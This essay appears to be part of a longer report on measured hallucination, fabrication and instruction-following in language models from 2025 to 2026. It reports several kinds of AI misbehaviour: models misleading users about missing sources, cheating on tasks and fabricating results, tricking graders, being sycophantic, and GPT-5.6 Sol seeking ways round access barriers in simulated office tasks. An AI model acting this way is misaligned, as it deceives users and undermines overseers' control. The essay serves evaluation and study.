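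People who independently checked claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did, which fits the earlier evidence about what raters overlook. Still, disagreement on 25% of claims is high, given that the grader marked at most 13% of claims as wrong in the published results. Either OpenAI's sample contained an unusual number of doubtful claims, or the people and the grader often objected to different claims. The large gap between GPT-5 and o3 is more trustworthy than the exact error rates.

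On open-ended prompts from LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. This was true both with and without browsing, so better searching can't be the main reason for the gap. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, where each question asks for a single fact. A model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of, so the newer model may have become better at choosing what to include without knowing much more.

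The rate of incorrect claims then rose with GPT-5.1 and fell with GPT-5.2. The news site AIGazine, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports that 1.1% of claims were incorrect for GPT-5's reasoning model, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The shares of answers with at least one major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. These figures shouldn't be compared with those OpenAI published in August. GPT-5's rate per claim is about a quarter of the August figure, but its rate per answer is higher, so the prompts or the grading must have changed.

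### Newer releases in 2026

OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, on 6 August 2026. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that OpenAI found answers with at least one factual error to be about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. But OpenAI had also tuned the new version to give shorter answers. At a constant error rate of 4% per sentence, cutting answers from five sentences to two would make answers with an error 58% less common. The 68% drop could therefore be due mostly to fewer errors per sentence or mostly to shorter answers.

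GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI tested it on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, and found that it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The gains were largest when the model had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use.

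The choice of prompts may also favour the newer model. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors are unrelated. On the questions the first model got wrong, it will be wrong every time if it repeats its answers, while the second will be wrong only 10% of the time, even though both have the same overall error rate. How far this affects Astra's result depends on how many of the reports concerned Sol itself.

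GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, came out on 26 October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model's error rate at low reasoning effort was 16.7% on OpenAI's internal set of prompts that tend to provoke errors, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. At maximum effort the rate fell by 18 points to 4.3%. OpenAI says this nearly matches GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra*.

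By these numbers, the older Terra had an error rate of about 22% at maximum effort. Longer reasoning, with no new training, thus lowered the model's error rate by 31 points, close to the 37-point drop from the new release at low effort. A comparison between releases means little unless both models use the same reasoning setting. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), OpenAI also cautions that the result is specific to this test and may differ in everyday conversations.

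Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on AA-Omniscience v1.1, which is scored from −100 to 100 and gives models no access to search. If this net score and Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% come from the same run, the model answered about 59 of every 100 questions correctly and only 5 incorrectly, and presumably declined most of the rest. Tom's Hardware took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts. On these figures, Carbon does lack many of the facts tested, but it seldom makes up an answer. Google also says that Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims than Gemini 4 Argon, which it released two weeks earlier.

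### Summaries and reports

There is less evidence on closed-domain tasks, and it is less encouraging. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 and GPT-4o each hallucinated in between 1.2% and 1.5% of the short summaries on Vectara's leaderboard. The change that sharply cut errors in ordinary conversations made little difference here, perhaps because there were few errors left to remove. GPT-5 mini had a rate of 4.9%, among the highest for any OpenAI model. GPT-5's small reasoning model often declined to answer on SimpleQA, but TechRepublic doesn't specify which small version Vectara tested, so the two results may not describe the same model. If they do, learning to decline questions didn't teach the model to keep its summaries to the source text.

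The hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 1.1% in the experimental version to 2.6% in the preview version that replaced it. Claude Opus 4.1, Llama 4 and Grok 4 all had rates between 4% and 5%.

Uwe Peters and his colleagues found far more distortion in 4,900 summaries of scientific papers, which they collected from ten models over a year. ČT24's *AI si o vědě vymýšlí jako bulvár, varuje studie* reports that six of the ten models systematically exaggerated, for example by turning "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". In the worst results, 73% of summaries contained exaggerations. Models were nearly five times as likely as human authors to generalise too broadly, and newer models such as GPT-4o did worse than older ones.

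The difference from Vectara's 1% to 5% is probably due mostly to different definitions of a fault. A changed tense adds no name or number, so a checker that scores the whole summary could easily miss it, but the change might matter to a doctor. Antena 3's *Chatboții AI simplifică excesiv studiile științifice și omit detalii esențiale* reports that Llama's summary of a diabetes study left out the drug's dose, frequency and effects.

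Peters and his colleagues also told the models to avoid inaccuracies, and overgeneralised conclusions became about twice as common as with a plain request for a summary. This is a failure of both constraint-following and faithfulness, and a program that counts words or bullets would not detect it. The Claude models were the exception and did well throughout. The study appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* on 30 April 2025, so it does not cover models released since.

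Anthropic published a stricter test with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Models had to write financial reports, and a report failed if an automatic checker found a single invented figure or quotation. Opus 5.5 passed 16 of 18 attempts and earlier models passed none, according to Exame (2026), which cites Anthropic's announcement. With only 18 attempts, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 99%. The all-or-nothing rule also magnifies small differences in accuracy. If a report contains 100 items and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently, it passes about 5% of the time. At 99.9%, it passes about 90% of the time. Opus 5.5 could therefore be only a few percentage points more accurate per item than earlier models, although the pass rate is what matters to a bank that wants to publish the report.

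### Missing sources

Some of the sharpest falls occurred where the model needed a source and didn't have one. For GPT-5, OpenAI removed the images from a test about scientific charts and broke the browsing tool in another test, then measured how often the model misled the user about it:

| Situation | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The image is missing | 87% | 9% |
| The browsing tool is broken | 61% | 11% |
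| A coding task can't be completed | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI had trained the model specifically for these cases by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, with disabled tools or missing content, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them. A model would need this kind of reward to learn to handle the hospital buyer's request for ten suppliers. The effect was weaker on AbstentionBench, a public test less familiar to the model, made up of questions that have no proper answer. The rate of correct abstention there rose only from 44% to 53%. The measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but the model seems to have learned to report missing images and broken tools better than it learned to recognise unanswerable questions.

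The problem persisted in longer tasks. In its card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". OpenAI also reported that when their search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran that test at maximum reasoning effort and without the standing instructions it normally uses against such behaviour.

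### Standing instructions and limits on action

Developers publish less about explicit constraints in deployed models, and what they publish mostly concerns safety. OpenAI trains its models to put OpenAI's instructions above those of the company using the model, and the company's instructions above the user's. In one test of this ranking, a standing instruction forbids a certain phrase and a user tries to make the model write it. GPT-5's fast model did worse on these tests than before, and OpenAI promised a fix. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions.

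Limits that the model meets during a task are harder for it to follow. OpenAI placed models in simulated office tasks where a warning or an access error blocked the way. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have been trained on it. Together, the two results suggest that following instructions isn't a single ability, since a model can obey an explicit ban almost perfectly and still look for a way round a less direct one in nearly a fifth of runs. Neither result shows whether Astra would keep a summary to three bullet points.

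### Fifty old behaviours tested again

In November 2026, researchers reported on how long published faults of language models last. They chose 50 widely cited behaviours from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025 and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. They described the analysis in a blog post that was not peer reviewed, and *Nature* covered it. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after their publication. The newest models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist.

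Some developers may have read the same papers and trained their models on these prompts, but that can't be the whole explanation. The habit of overcomplicating simple mathematics faded about six weeks after a paper described it. That left little time to retrain and release a model, so the change was probably already under way.

Three tendencies had grown stronger in the retest, which covered 20 models. Models approved of users' preferences more often, favoured their own writing more over that of people and other models, and were worse at producing random numbers. The increase in approval does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's report that sycophancy in real conversations was 69% to 75% lower with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o. That comparison involves only two models, and a model could accept fewer false claims while praising more of users' choices, since approving of someone's taste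 need not involve saying anything false. Preference tuning is a plausible cause of the increase because it trains models on what people like, but the retest doesn't establish this.

Meanwhile, invented references are becoming more common in published research. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, raised this in response to the retest, and thinks that wider use of language models, including older ones, is the probable reason. Two large counts support the trend but differ greatly in size:

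* A team from the United States and Finland checked half a million papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and found more than 1,100 suspected fake references, with the rate rising, as Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* reports.
* A preprint described in ERR Novaator's *Analüüs* examined 111 million references in four repositories and estimated nearly 147,000 invented ones for 2025 alone. The share had been stable until it began to climb steeply in mid-2024.

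The counts must use very different standards of proof, so the true number is uncertain. Neither count contradicts the retest, because the total also depends on how many references researchers request. If a new model invents references a tenth as often as an old one, but researchers request twenty times as many, the total doubles. Papers also appear months after their authors write them, so recent ones may contain references from older models. The preprint also found that 85.3% of the faulty references in biology preprints later published in journals remained in the published version. Authors, reviewers and editors missed most of these references, although whether a reference exists is one of the easiest things to check.

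### Credit and blame for post-training

Diogo Almeida, one of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, now argues that RLHF "is not useful" and blames it for "mode dropping, overconfidence, and an overall lack of reliability". Mode dropping means a model stops producing some kinds of answer it could give before. Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can’t hallucinate* reports these remarks and disputes his description of himself as a co-creator of ChatGPT, noting that RLHF is nearly five years older than the paper. Almeida also has a commercial interest in this criticism, since his company, TypeSafe, has raised $40 million for a model called Jev, which he says can't hallucinate.

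Some evidence supports the claim that preference tuning makes models overconfident. GPT-4's base model was better calibrated than the finished assistant, and reward models have favoured answers merely for claiming more confidence. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5 system card that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

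But in the same card, OpenAI credits post-training with some of the falls. It rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks, and it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. It also considers changing post-training more effective than changing the system prompt. OpenAI has as much commercial interest in its account as Almeida has in his, and it published no version of GPT-5 trained without these rewards for comparison. Still, the falls were steep in the situations OpenAI says it trained for, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning on judged answers can only make models less reliable. Almeida's criticism is more convincing when applied to rewarding whatever raters like.

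Peter Ruppersberg, who developed AI to guide doctors during heart procedures and now runs the Swiss start-up Ammonix, traces hallucination to an earlier stage of training. He told Exame that language models are trained to predict the next word and continue the conversation, not to measure what they know. This agrees with the theory of why base models make errors, but it doesn't explain why some finished models decline to answer much more often than others.

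Jev doesn't invent sentences because it only chooses from a list of at most 255 options that the developer supplies. Protos argues that this makes the claim that Jev doesn't hallucinate true but trivial, since hallucination requires phrases or factual claims. Protos concedes too much, because a choice from a fixed list can also be unsupported, like the customer moods that GPT-5.5 made up when filling in forms. Ruppersberg's company also restricts its system to a fixed set of decisions, but that system abstains when its confidence is low or a case is unlike those it trained on. It can then ask for more information or call in a human expert.
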